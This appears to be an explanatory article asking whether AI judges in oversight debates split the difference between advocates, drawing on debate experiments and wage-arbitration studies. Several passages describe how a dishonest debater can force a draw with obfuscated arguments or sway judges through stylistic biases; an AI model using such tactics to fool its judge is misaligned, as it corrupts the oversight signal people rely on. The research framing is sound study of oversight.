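# Do AI judges split the difference between opposing advocates?

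## What a split verdict is and when it is a mistake

Debate is a method for overseeing AI systems in which two systems argue opposing sides of a question before a judge who is weaker than they are, or knows less, and who decides between them. The judge may be a person but is often another language model, since human time is scarce. Debate addresses a problem called scalable oversight. Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings become unreliable once the answers are too hard for people to check. In a debate, a second system finds the flaws, and the judge only has to weigh them.

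A *split verdict* is a decision that lies between the two advocates' positions, such as a middle sum, a tie, shared blame or a confidence near 50%. Many split verdicts are correct. *Compromise bias* is a tendency towards split verdicts beyond what the evidence and the judge's goal justify. It is an open question whether AI judges have this bias. No published experiment seems to measure it directly in an oversight debate with graded verdicts, so the evidence has to come from related settings (wage arbitration, shopping, and AI systems that grade other AI systems), each of which is only partly relevant to debate.

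### The debate game and its judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human then reads the exchange and names the winner, having been told, for example, to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes both towards whatever wins.

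Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of attack and reply until it reaches a point she can settle for herself, without surveying everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali. If Alice gives up on Alaska halfway and proposes Hawaii, she loses. The scheme depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie in this game, a claim that Irving and colleagues left to experiment. Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges have tended to do better with debate, according to the summary in *Human-LLM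 Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

The rules don't allow a draw, but when a question is too hard, Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. A judge who accepts Alice's argument has picked a winner rather than split the verdict, because "nobody can tell" is a position that one agent defends and the other attacks. Irving and colleagues also noted that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that we can know nothing for certain.

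The judge's errors matter because the debaters learn from its verdicts. Those verdicts can also train other models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate helps a weak judge give better reward labels to a stronger model's answers. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out how a developer might one day argue that a system trained through debate is safe. They expect the judge's random errors to average out over training, but they worry about systematic errors, which repeatedly reward the same wrong behaviour. A bias towards compromise would be systematic, and it would help whichever debater has the weaker case, because that debater gains from a draw. Buhl and colleagues describe one known way to reach a draw, the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater has enough computation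 to find. Under the classic rules, a dishonest debater can use such an argument to avoid losing.

Experimenters have already found other systematic errors in judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people each to judge one AI-written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, they had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a weakness of human judgement, such as a liking for jargon or length, without changing the facts of the story. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. The rewriting helped the accuser of an innocent suspect as often as the accuser of the culprit, so the gain came from style rather than truth. Typical debates may show a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge. AI judges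 are no steadier. In the twelve bias tests of *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median language-model judge of 2026 changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain.

### Verdict formats

The people in the detective experiment had to name a suspect, so they could not split the difference. How far a judge can compromise depends on the *verdict format*, the set of decisions it is allowed to make.

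| Verdict format | What the judge may return | What a split looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | The name of one side | Nothing: the format rules it out |
| One side or a tie | A name, or a tie | The tie |
| Score | A number on a scale, such as −1 to 1 | A number near the centre |
| Probability | The chance that a given side is right | A figure near 50% |
| Sum | An amount of money or another quantity | An amount between the two demands |

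The original debate game requires the judge to pick a winner. Irving and colleagues also considered having the judge give Alice a score from −1 to 1, with Bob receiving the negative of it. When only winning counts, an agent that is behind has nothing to lose by trying a wild or misleading argument, because a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one. A graded score removes the incentive for such a gamble if it worsens the agent's average result. But they were unsure how to ask human judges for smooth scores, and a scale with a midpoint lets a hesitant judge avoid choosing a side.

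A judge who would have called a draw is still undecided when forced to pick a winner, and may choose for an irrelevant reason, such as who spoke first. (Favouring a side because of its place in the order is called *position bias*.) The record then shows only whether the answer was right or wrong, so readers can't tell whether the judge was undecided or misled.

Many experiments ask the judge both to pick a side and to give a confidence. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about short stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, could not read. They told the judge that "There is a true, correct answer", that it must make a decision, and that it should reply with only one debater's name and a confidence of at least 50%. Their sample replies are Debater A at 91% and Debater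 B at 63%. The judge cannot return a tie or propose a third answer, but it can still split by naming a side at 51%. This matters because each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in that debater's side, so Debater A would earn almost the same reward whether the judge chose A at 51% or B at 51%.

The format also includes how the experimenter measures the judge's confidence. When Arnesen and colleagues asked the untuned judge for a figure, it was badly overconfident. They trained it further on human verdicts and then used the probability it assigned to each debater's name as the next piece of text, instead of the figure it wrote. Two teams could use the same prompt and still report quite different amounts of hedging if they measured confidence differently.

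### When the middle is the right place to be

We can call a split verdict a mistake only if we know what the judge believed beforehand, what she was trying to achieve, and how often she is right.

Start with her beliefs. The weight of what she has heard is the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of hearing these speeches if side A is right, divided by the probability of hearing them if side B is right. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives

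odds after the debate = odds before the debate × likelihood ratio.

Two equally strong cases have a likelihood ratio of 1, so an even debate should leave the judge at her prior, the probability she started with. If she began with a probability of 0.9 for side A, her odds were 9 to 1, and multiplying them by 1 doesn't change them. If she moves to 0.5, she has treated the speeches as nine times more likely if B is right than if A is right, which an even debate doesn't support.

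The strength of a case here means how much it favors one answer over the other, not how eloquent it is. If an advocate could have made an equally good case for either answer, making one for a particular answer is no evidence that the answer is right. Two brilliant speeches and two feeble ones can both have a ratio of 1, so the arithmetic gives no special reason to compromise when both cases are eloquent.

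Debate experiments mostly hide this error because they start the judge at 50%. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave human judges one right and one wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories they had not read, and randomly assigned debaters to the answers. General knowledge was almost no help, and in 91% of the debates the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%. With a prior like that, returning to the prior and drifting to the middle give about the same number. Outside the laboratory, the prior is seldom so even. If a system's answers are right nine times in ten and a skilled critic disputes every one, a judge who responds to each evenly matched dispute with 50% ignores most of what she knew beforehand.

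The judge's goal matters as much as her beliefs. A builder claims 100 for a job, and the client replies that the contract was void and nothing is due. One of them is right, and the judge thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If she awards the amount *a* and wants to minimise the expected square of her error, she minimises

½*a*² + ½(100 − *a*)²,

which is smallest at *a* = 50. The expected squared error there is 2,500, against 5,000 at either end. Yet an award of 50 is never right. A judge whose only aim is to be exactly correct should pick 0 or 100 and be right half the time. And if every unit of error counts the same, the expected error is 50 whatever she awards, so she has no reason to seek the middle or to avoid it.

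Now suppose the evidence favours the builder, with a 70% chance that the full 100 is due. A judge who wants to minimise squared error should award 70, while one who wants to be exactly right, or to minimise plain distance from the truth, should award 100. Awarding 50 is a mistake under all three goals, so cases like this can help distinguish compromise bias from a defensible preference for moderation. The example assumes that the client owes either everything or nothing. If the work was half finished, 50 may be what the client owes.

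Lawyers have argued over the same choice for decades. Civil courts in common-law countries normally award a claimant full damages if the case is more probable than not, and nothing otherwise. Defenders of this all-or-nothing rule usually argue that it keeps down the number of wrong verdicts. The alternative is to multiply the damages by the probability that the defendant is liable. Kaye (1982), in *The Limits of the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard*, compared such rules using statistical decision theory and found all-or-nothing appropriate in most cases with a single potential defendant, and the weighted rule appropriate in certain cases with several. *All-or-Nothing, or Something* (2021) notes that courts also make exceptions to all-or-nothing, especially over causation and the estimation of damages. Abramowicz (2001), in *A Compromise Approach to Compromise Verdicts*, suggested that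 mixed verdicts may be a promising way to accommodate different views of what the law should be.

An oversight debate about a matter of fact is closer to the builder's case than to a dispute over what the law should be. Even so, the right answer depends on what the judge is asked for. A judge who is 70% sure should name the more likely side every time if asked to pick one, but should say 70% if asked for a probability.

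That leaves her track record, which shows her *calibration*, the match between her stated confidence and the share of her verdicts that prove right. If she says 60% in 100 debates and is right in 85 of them, luck is not a plausible explanation, because a calibrated judge would have been right in about 60, give or take 5. She knew more than she admitted and was hedging by 25 points.

Some scoring rules penalize this kind of hedging. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Without that penalty, a judge who always says 50% scores −1. The hedger averages about −0.82, but she would have averaged about −0.61 if she had said 85%. Under this rule, a judge does best on average by reporting exactly what she believes.

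Their human judges did show some of it. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be underconfident when two people debated and overconfident when they heard a single human consultant. Above 90%, they were overconfident in both settings. A pull towards the middle would produce the underconfidence in debates, but a judge can be underconfident for other reasons, such as not knowing how good she is.

Most of the evidence on AI judges points the other way, toward overconfidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) treats this overconfidence as an established fact, and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which covers 14 models, also reports it. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares a judge's stated probabilities with the outcomes for 490 pairs of answers. Where the judge's stated probability that the first answer was better averaged 88%, that answer won 76%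 of the time. Where it averaged 69%, the answer won only 46% of the time. These results are evidence against a general habit of hedging, but weaker evidence against compromise bias in debate, because the judges compared finished answers and heard no advocates. A model that is overconfident in ordinary grading might still favor a compromise after hearing two skilled advocates.

### Three measurements

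Three measurements help to find compromise bias, and no one of them is enough alone.

*Distance from the midpoint* is the simplest measure. For a sum, the award minus the lower demand, divided by the gap between the demands, equals 0.5 when the split is exact. This is worth calculating even when a verdict reads like a compromise. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) told five language models to play two opposed roles at once, such as buyer and seller, and had another model label the form of each answer and score its lean. Of the 4,348 answers labelled as compromises, 35% were off the midpoint. For buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises leaned towards the buyer. The experiment had no debate and no separate judge, but a "balanced" verdict from an arbitrator or an AI judge could hide the same kind of lean.

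The most telling test is *sensitivity to the advocates' positions, with the facts held fixed*. Suppose the documents in a dispute over a repair bill support a charge of 40. The customer offers 20 and the garage asks for 60. An award of 40 could come from a judge who read the documents or from one who split the difference. If the garage instead asks for 100 on the same documents, the first judge still awards 40, but the second awards 60, because splitting the difference adds half of any increase in the demand to the award. The test's one weakness is that the garage may know something the documents omit. A higher demand is then evidence, and a judge who raises the award a little may be learning from it. An experimenter can rule this out by setting the demands at random and telling the judge so.

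*Calibration* can only be measured on questions with known answers, so it is of no use where people disagree about values. A judge can also be perfectly calibrated but useless, for example by saying 50% in every debate when each side is right half the time. Michael and colleagues found a mild form of this. Their debates between AI systems had the lowest calibration error of any condition when they counted the judges' probabilities at every turn, apparently because so many of those probabilities were between 50% and 60%.

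## Wage arbitrators and the parties' final offers

In the 1980s economists ran experiments similar to the repair-bill test on professional arbitrators. They changed the demands in pay disputes, kept the facts the same and looked at the effect on the award. Although the judges were human, the experiments show how to measure a pull towards the middle when the judge may name any figure.

Pay arbitration sets the wages in a new contract when a union and an employer can't agree. Compulsory pay arbitration is used almost entirely in the public sector, according to Benson's encyclopedia entry *Arbitration*. Governments that forbid police officers to strike need another way to end a deadlock. In *conventional arbitration*, the arbitrator hears both sides and can award any amount, and the award is binding. She usually knows each side's final offer, which is the last figure it put forward.

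Critics have long charged that conventional arbitrators take the midpoint of the two final offers, which would give both parties a reason to exaggerate. Bloom (1988), in *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes*, lists three reasons why an arbitrator might do so: she may want to look fair to both sides so that they will hire her again, splitting is less work than studying the evidence, and she may learn something from the offers about what settlement would suit the parties. The first reason is strong in New Jersey, where, as Farber and Bazerman (1984) explain in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, a state commission sends the parties a list of seven arbitrators and each party strikes out three. An AI judge earns no fees, so the first reason doesn't apply to it, but the other two could.

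### The award model

Economists write the arbitrator's decision as a weighted average:

award = *w* × midpoint of the offers + (1 − *w*) × the arbitrator's reading of the facts.

Her reading of the facts is what she would award if she never saw the offers. Suppose the facts support a rise of 6%, the employer offers 4% and the union asks for 12%, so the midpoint of the offers is 8%. If *w* = 0, she ignores the offers and awards 6%. The award rises with *w*, to 6.7% at *w* = 0.35 and 8% at *w* = 1, where she splits the difference and ignores the facts.

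If the union now asks for 14%, the midpoint rises by one point and the award rises by *w*. An experimenter who can change a demand without changing the facts can therefore calculate *w* from the change in the award.

A positive *w* can arise without compromise bias. Like the garage in the repair dispute, the union may know something that the documents omit. The arbitrator may also think that an award far from both offers would be unworkable, however well the facts support it. Unlike the disputed facts in most oversight debates, the fair wage for a police officer has no answer key.

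### Why real awards can't settle the matter

Estimating *w* from how close real awards come to the midpoint can mislead, as Farber (1981) explained in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration*. The parties bargain with a rough idea of what the arbitrator will award. The employer has no reason to offer more than that, and the union has no reason to accept less, so the bargaining tends to stall with one party on each side of the expected award. Bloom credits the same argument to Ashenfelter, in *Evidence on US Experiences with Dispute Resolution Systems*.

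Here are three invented towns with an arbitrator who never looks at the offers.

| Town | Rise the facts support | Employer's offer | Union's offer | Midpoint | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 3% | 1% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Middling | 6% | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Rich | 9% | 7% | 11% | 9% | 9% |

Every award is exactly at the midpoint of the offers, so a researcher who had only the offers and the awards would estimate *w* at 1. Its true value is 0, because the facts determined both the offers and the awards.

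Recording the facts and controlling for them helps, but not enough. Bazerman and Farber (1983), in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, pointed out that a researcher never has all the facts that came out at the hearing. If the middling town has been losing officers to its neighbours, for example, the union asks for more, the employer offers more, and the arbitrator awards more. If no dataset records those losses, the higher offers seem to have raised the award. Bloom and Ashenfelter had earlier tried to avoid this problem by using real police awards from New Jersey, but Bloom concedes that their test was weak and that its result changed when they used a more detailed statistical model.

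Some awards at the midpoint are settlements the parties reached themselves. In a comment published with Bloom's study, Morris Horowitz, an economist and practising arbitrator, says that the parties often agree on a figure in private but can't admit it to union members or voters. They place their "final" positions evenly on either side of that figure and ask the arbitrator to announce it as her own award, so to outsiders she appears to have split the difference.

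An experimenter can solve this problem by setting the offers. In the middling town, they could raise the union's offer from 8% to 12% and change nothing else. The midpoint would rise to 8%, but an arbitrator who ignores the offers would still award 6%.

### Twenty-five invented disputes

Bazerman and Farber mailed 25 invented disputes to the members of the National Academy of Arbitrators and to people who had attended a regional meeting of another arbitration body, 584 in all. Of the 64 who sent back usable answers, 59 decided all 25 cases.

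Each case was a paragraph with seven variables, and it contained everything the arbitrator knew. Five variables were facts: the inflation rate, recent pay rises in comparable contracts, the local wage for similar work, the present wage and the employer's financial health. The other two were the final offers. Each variable had five levels, and each level appeared exactly once with each level of every other variable. For instance, the highest union demand appeared once with each of the five inflation rates, so a high demand did not indicate high inflation.

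One case concerned a broadcasting company whose workers earned $8.44 an hour. Inflation was 11%, comparable contracts gave raises of about 8%, and the company's outlook was fair. Management offered 1.4% and the union wanted 13.2%. The arbitrators awarded 7.9% on average, which is close to the midpoint of 7.3% and even closer to the 8% in comparable contracts. One case can't show whether arbitrators split the difference or follow the facts. Across 25 cases, the midpoint often differed from what the facts supported, and the awards followed the facts more closely. The facts alone accounted for 43% of the variation in the awards, and the midpoint alone for 20%.

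When Bazerman and Farber assumed the same weight for all cases, they estimated *w* at 0.36, with a standard error of about 0.04. (Their papers report the weight on the facts, which is 1 − *w*.) The estimate rules out both an arbitrator who only splits the difference and one who ignores the offers.

They then let the weight depend on how far apart the offers were. The estimate of *w* was 0.76 when the offers were 1.3 percentage points apart, 0.35 at the average gap of 6.75 points, and 0.16 at about 12 points, the widest gap in the survey. As the gap widened, the arbitrators relied more on the facts. Bazerman and Farber interpret this to mean that extreme offers look unreasonable and lose influence. The heavy weight on close offers does little harm, since the midpoint of two nearly equal figures is close to both.

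This can mislead a researcher trying to measure *w*. Bazerman and Farber calculated what their fitted model predicts when the facts support 6% and the employer offers 5%. If the union asks for 10%, the predicted award is 6.7%. It rises to 6.9% at a demand of 15%, then falls back to 6.7% at 20% because the higher demand counts for less. The last figure is an extrapolation, since a 20% demand makes the gap between the offers wider than any in the survey. A researcher who tested only the demands of 10% and 20% would see no change in the award and might conclude that the offers had no influence.

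The size of *w* also depends on how one treats awards that weren't between the two offers. In about a quarter of the 1,522 decisions, the arbitrator awarded exactly what one party had offered, and in another 196 the award was outside the range of the offers. The offers were unrelated to the facts, so in some cases the facts supported an award outside that range, such as 12% when the offers were 5% and 9%. Many arbitrators seem to have responded by awarding the nearer offer. Such an award isn't a compromise, since one party gets everything it asked for, but the offers still limited it.

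Farber and Bazerman assumed that a different process had produced these cases, so they treated them separately and estimated *w* only for awards strictly between the offers. The weight on the facts was then 0.75 plus 1.69 times the gap, with the gap written as a proportion. At the average gap, *w* is about 0.14, less than half the earlier 0.35. Part of the earlier figure was therefore probably due to a reluctance to go outside the offers, not a pull towards the middle. The published version of *Arbitrator Decision Making* (1985) reported that the facts outweighed the offers in all cases and rejected the split-the-difference view.

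### Four real towns

Bloom thought the method was clever but the cases were too artificial. He wrote that some of the offers must have looked like typing errors. In early 1984 he sent out his own cases, based on four police pay disputes from New Jersey. Each arbitrator received a file with the bargaining history, both sides' arguments, statistical exhibits and a summary of the state's arbitration law, including the criteria arbitrators had to weigh.

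While preparing the files, Bloom noticed that the parties' arguments never implied one exact figure. A case for 9% would work just as well for 8% or 10%, so he made three versions of each file that differed only in the offers. He sent out 527 exercises and got 55 awards back, each from a different arbitrator.

| Town | Employer's offer | Union's offer | Midpoint | Average award | Arbitrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
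| Camden | 6.0% | 8.0% | 7.0% | 6.33% | 3 |
| Camden | 4.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% | 6.00% | 4 |
| Camden | 2.0% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 4.93% | 3 |
| Mount Olive | 7.4% | 9.8% | 8.6% | 7.68% | 4 |
| Mount Olive | 6.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 7.60% | 5 |
| Mount Olive | 6.0% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 7.18% | 6 |
| Mahwah | 8.0% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 8.93% | 3 |
| Mahwah | 6.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 7.50% | 6 |
| Mahwah | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.0% | 7.60% | 7 |
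| North Bergen | 0.0% | 14.0% | 7.0% | 6.97% | 3 |
| North Bergen | 3.5% | 9.0% | 6.25% | 5.70% | 5 |
| North Bergen | 0.0% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 4.30% | 6 |

North Bergen is the clearest example. The employer offered nothing in two of the versions, while the union asked for 9% in one and 14% in the other. The average award was 2.67 points higher when the union asked for 14%, and exact splitting would have made it 2.5 points higher. But one average comes from six arbitrators and the other from three.

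In Bloom's regression on all 55 awards, the town a dispute came from explained 34% of the variation by itself. Adding the midpoint raised the figure to 45% and almost eliminated the differences between towns. The coefficient on the midpoint, which is his estimate of *w*, was 0.88, with a standard error of 0.28. He concluded that arbitrators tend to split the difference and make little further systematic use of the facts. He remarked that a computer could do the job more cheaply by averaging the offers and adding random noise.

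The awards varied considerably around the regression's predictions. Only 8 of the 55 awards were exactly at the midpoint, and a typical award was 1.4 percentage points away from its predicted value, while the standard deviation of all the awards was only 1.8 points. Bloom therefore describes splitting as a tendency of arbitrators as a group, not as a feature of any particular decision. He suspects that each arbitrator does weigh the facts, but that they weigh them so differently that the effect looks random. Each arbitrator also wrote a paragraph of reasons, and almost all of them justified the award by the facts of the case. A judge's written reasons may therefore not reveal how much the offers influenced her.

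### Why the two answers differ

The argument about positioning can't explain the disagreement, because in both experiments the researchers chose the offers. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Two standard errors either side of Bloom's 0.88 give a range from about 0.3 to 1.4, which just includes Bazerman and Farber's 0.35 (though not the lower figure of 0.14). By far the most precise of his separate estimates for each town is 0.37, for Mount Olive, which is close to Bazerman and Farber's 0.35. The other three run from 0.79 to 1.38, with standard errors of 0.6 or more. Fifty-five awards are enough to show that the offers mattered, but too few to distinguish an arbitrator who fully splits the difference from one who goes a third of the way to the midpoint.

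Bloom would also have had trouble detecting any use of the facts, because he had only four sets of them and his offers stayed near the real ones, so the towns where the facts favoured a bigger rise also had higher offers. As he acknowledges, his results don't show that the arbitrators ignored the facts. Bazerman and Farber varied each fact separately over 25 cases, so they could see its effect directly. They also had each arbitrator decide every case, which makes it easier to separate the influence of the offers from differences between arbitrators.

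But arbitrators may also have behaved differently in the two experiments. Bloom's offers were believable and came with arguments, so it made sense to learn from them. Bazerman and Farber's offers were unrelated to the facts, and the arbitrators may have noticed. The facts in their cases were also easier to use. An arbitrator who reads that comparable contracts are giving 8% almost has the award already, while one with a file of statistical exhibits has to turn them into a percentage, and the midpoint of the offers is a convenient place to start. If this is right, *w* rises when the offers are credible and the evidence is hard to convert into a number, so it isn't a fixed trait of a judge. Neither experiment tested this, and Bloom found no sign that *w* fell as his offers moved apart.

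The two experiments share some weaknesses. About one arbitrator in ten took part, nobody was paid, and there was no hearing. Horowitz had received six such surveys in a year and admitted that he hadn't thought equally hard about each. He added that arbitrators who are used to announcing privately agreed figures may not hesitate to split the difference in an academic exercise.

### What a test of AI judges should copy

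None of this establishes the value of *w* for a language model, but the same design would work on an AI judge, which is much easier to test this way than an arbitrator. Bloom could show each arbitrator only one version of a file, because anyone who saw two would have spotted the trick. A language model can judge all the versions in separate sessions with no memory of the others, so differences between judges no longer hide the effect, and thousands of verdicts cost little.

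Bloom's files are the better model for the materials. The advocates should make real arguments, and the experimenter should move their figures only within the range that those arguments support. Otherwise the judge may dismiss a demand as absurd, and the test will miss a pull that plausible demands exert. Several demands are better than two, as Bazerman and Farber's example shows. It would also help to widen the gap without moving the midpoint, as Bloom did in Camden. The average award there fell from 6.00% to 4.93%, although the midpoint stayed at 6%. With three or four arbitrators in each group, the drop may be due to chance, but a model that contains only the midpoint can't explain such a change.

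The experiment should also change the facts while the demands stay the same, as Bazerman and Farber's cases do. A judge who awards 5% in every dispute would pass a test that changed only the demands, because they don't affect her awards, but she would fail once the facts changed. Some cases should also have a correct answer outside the range between the two demands, so that the experimenter can tell a judge who is drawn to the middle from one who merely won't go beyond what an advocate has asked for.

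The design needs a question with a numerical answer, such as how much a repair should cost or how many people a policy would affect. Most oversight debates so far have given the judge two fixed answers and asked for the probability that one of them is correct. The advocates' positions are then always 0% and 100%, so the midpoint is always 50%. Because these positions are fixed, the experimenter can't estimate *w* by changing them and has to vary the strength of the evidence instead, on questions where the right probability is known.

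## Final-offer arbitration, which removes the middle

An arbitrator who leans towards the midpoint of the offers gives both parties a reason to make more extreme offers. In the award model, *w* is the weight she puts on the midpoint. A union that asks for one point more raises the midpoint by half a point and the award by *w*/2, and an employer that offers one point less lowers the award by the same amount. Leaning towards the midpoint therefore distorts the offers as well as the award. The best-known remedy is final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one of the two offers.

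### What exaggeration pays

Suppose the facts support a 6% pay rise and the employer offers 4%. The table shows the award as the union raises its demand, first with *w* fixed at 0.2 and then with a *w* that shrinks as the offers move apart. The shrinking weight comes from *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Bazerman and Farber, 1987), which puts it at about 0.26, minus 0.015 for each percentage point between the offers.

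| Union's demand | Midpoint | Award, *w* fixed at 0.2 | Award, *w* shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6% | 6.00% | 6.00% |
| 12% | 8% | 6.40% | 6.27% |
| 16% | 10% | 6.80% | 6.30% |
| 20% | 12% | 7.20% | 6.09% |

With a fixed weight, every extra point in the demand is worth a tenth of a point in the award, however absurd the demand becomes. With a shrinking weight, the union does best by asking for about 14.5%, which gains it a third of a point, and any higher demand costs it money. (The last row extrapolates beyond the widest gap in the survey.)

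The employer can do the same. If it lowers its offer by as much as the union raises its demand, the midpoint stays at 6% and neither side gains, but either side would lose by returning to a moderate offer alone. With a fixed weight, the offers can drift apart without limit. Discounting extreme offers sets only a loose limit. On these figures, *w* reaches zero when the offers are 17 points apart, and parties who don't mind risk should keep exaggerating until the gap is about that wide.

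Critics say that conventional arbitration "chills" bargaining for this reason. Arbitrators often hear how the negotiations went, so a concession can hurt the party that made it. Bazerman and Farber imagine a union that would settle for 6% but whose best final demand is 10%. It hesitates to propose 8% because the employer may quote that offer at the hearing if the talks fail. Civil courts avoid this problem by refusing to admit settlement offers as evidence.

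### One offer or the other

In 1966, Carl Stevens proposed a different solution, *final-offer arbitration*, in which each party submits one figure and the arbitrator must adopt one of the two unchanged. Powers (2015) explains in *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* that the risk of losing outright was meant to bring the parties' offers together or, better still, make them settle. Major League Baseball uses the method for players' salaries. By 1981, ten American states prescribed it for some or all public employees, as many as prescribed conventional arbitration.

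In the standard model, the arbitrator has a private view of the fair award and picks the offer nearer to it. The parties don't know her view, but they agree on how likely each possible value is. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that her view is below *x*, *f*(*x*) the density of her view at *x*, and *m* its median. If the employer offers *e* and the union asks for *u*, the employer wins whenever her view is below the midpoint *M*. The expected award is

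*e* × *F*(*M*) + *u* × [1 − *F*(*M*)].

Now let the union raise its demand by a small amount *d*. It gains *d* whenever it still wins, which is worth *d* × [1 − *F*(*M*)] on average. But the midpoint rises by *d*/2, so the union now loses some cases it would have won. The probability of such a case is *f*(*M*) × *d*/2, and each one costs it *u* − *e*. At the union's best demand the gain equals the loss:

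1 − *F*(*M*) = ½(*u* − *e*) × *f*(*M*).

The same reasoning for the employer gives

*F*(*M*) = ½(*u* − *e*) × *f*(*M*).

The right-hand sides are identical, so *F*(*M*) must be ½, which puts the midpoint of the offers at the median of the arbitrator's view. Adding the two equations gives the distance between the offers:

*u* − *e* = 1/*f*(*m*).

For a normal distribution, the gap between the two offers is about 2.5 standard deviations. If the median is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, the employer offers 87.5 and the union asks for 112.5.

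The parties wouldn't stick to more moderate offers. Suppose they had offered 95 and 105. If the union asks for 1 more, it gains 1 in the half of cases it wins, or 0.5 on average. Its chance of winning falls by about 2 percentage points, but losing costs it only 10, so the average loss is 0.2. Exaggerating helps until the offers are 25 apart, when the average loss has also grown to 0.5.

Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, found that for most common distributions the offers end up at least two standard deviations apart, and concluded that the method may not do what its supporters wanted. Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, had shown that the more risk-averse party makes the more reasonable offer and wins more often, and that greater uncertainty about the arbitrator's view drives the offers further apart. These results depend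 on how the arbitrator decides. *Response to "Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration"* argues that the method is very effective under a different model of the arbitrator's behaviour.

Even in the standard model, final-offer arbitration considerably reduces exaggeration. For moderately risk-averse parties, Bazerman and Farber calculated a gap of 2.5 percentage points under final-offer arbitration and 13 under conventional arbitration. When they gave the midpoint more weight to reflect Bloom's finding that arbitrators mostly split the difference, the gap under conventional arbitration grew to 45 points.

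### How arbitrators choose

The 64 arbitrators who decided the 25 invented pay disputes also said which offer they would pick under final-offer rules. Farber and Bazerman found that they chose the offer nearer to their own view of a fair award, and that the facts shaped that view in almost the same way under conventional and final-offer rules. The part of their judgement that the facts didn't explain was also similar under both, with a correlation of 0.82. Some of this consistency may be artificial, because the arbitrators picked an offer immediately after writing down their conventional award. But they often disagreed with one another. In 14 of the 25 disputes, at least five arbitrators chose each offer, so real parties have good reason to be uncertain about which offer an arbitrator will pick.

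Field data from New Jersey mostly fit the same model. A 1977 law there sent police pay disputes to final-offer arbitration unless both sides agreed to conventional arbitration. Employers won only 27% to 35% of the final-offer cases in each of the first three years. Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983), in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, attribute this to the offers the two sides made rather than to a bias towards unions. In 1980 the unions asked for 8.5% on average and the employers offered 5.7%, so the midpoint was 7.1%. In conventional cases that year, arbitrators from the same panel awarded an average of 8.3%, so the unions were asking for little more than the arbitrators thought fair. The model failed in 1978, when employers won less often where union demands were higher, and Ashenfelter and Bloom blame confusion over the new law. In a larger set of 579 New Jersey cases from 1978 to 1995, a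 side was less likely to win the more aggressive its offer was, as the model predicts, according to Kong, Silveira and Tang (2025), in the online appendix to *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*.

Final-offer decisions can't show an experimenter whether an arbitrator is biased towards compromise, as Ashenfelter and Bloom proved. Suppose the offers are 4% and 12%, with a midpoint of 8%, and the facts support 6%. An arbitrator who ignores the offers thinks 6% is fair and picks 4%. One who puts a weight of 0.9 on the midpoint thinks 7.8% is fair and also picks 4%, because the bias moves her towards the midpoint but never past it. The same is true of any judge, human or AI, who must choose the nearer of two figures. The format therefore prevents the bias from changing the winner, but when the bias is strong, a small error could make a judge at 7.8% pick the wrong offer.

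The model also assumes a neutral arbitrator. Since 2022, American insurers and the doctors and hospitals outside their networks have used final-offer arbitration to settle what the insurer owes for surprise bills. If the arbitrators were neutral and both sides equally cautious, each side would win about half the time. *Arbitration and Negotiated Prices* (Chartock and Whaley, 2025) examined 560,476 disputes and found that the medical providers won 84% of them. The providers' median offer was about three times the benchmark, which is the median rate in the insurer's own contracts. The standard model fits these results only if arbitrators think a fair payment is about 11 times the benchmark. Chartock and Whaley don't believe that, and suspect instead that fees influence the rulings. Arbitration firms earn a fee for each dispute, and providers start nearly all the disputes, so a firm that rules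 for providers attracts more work.

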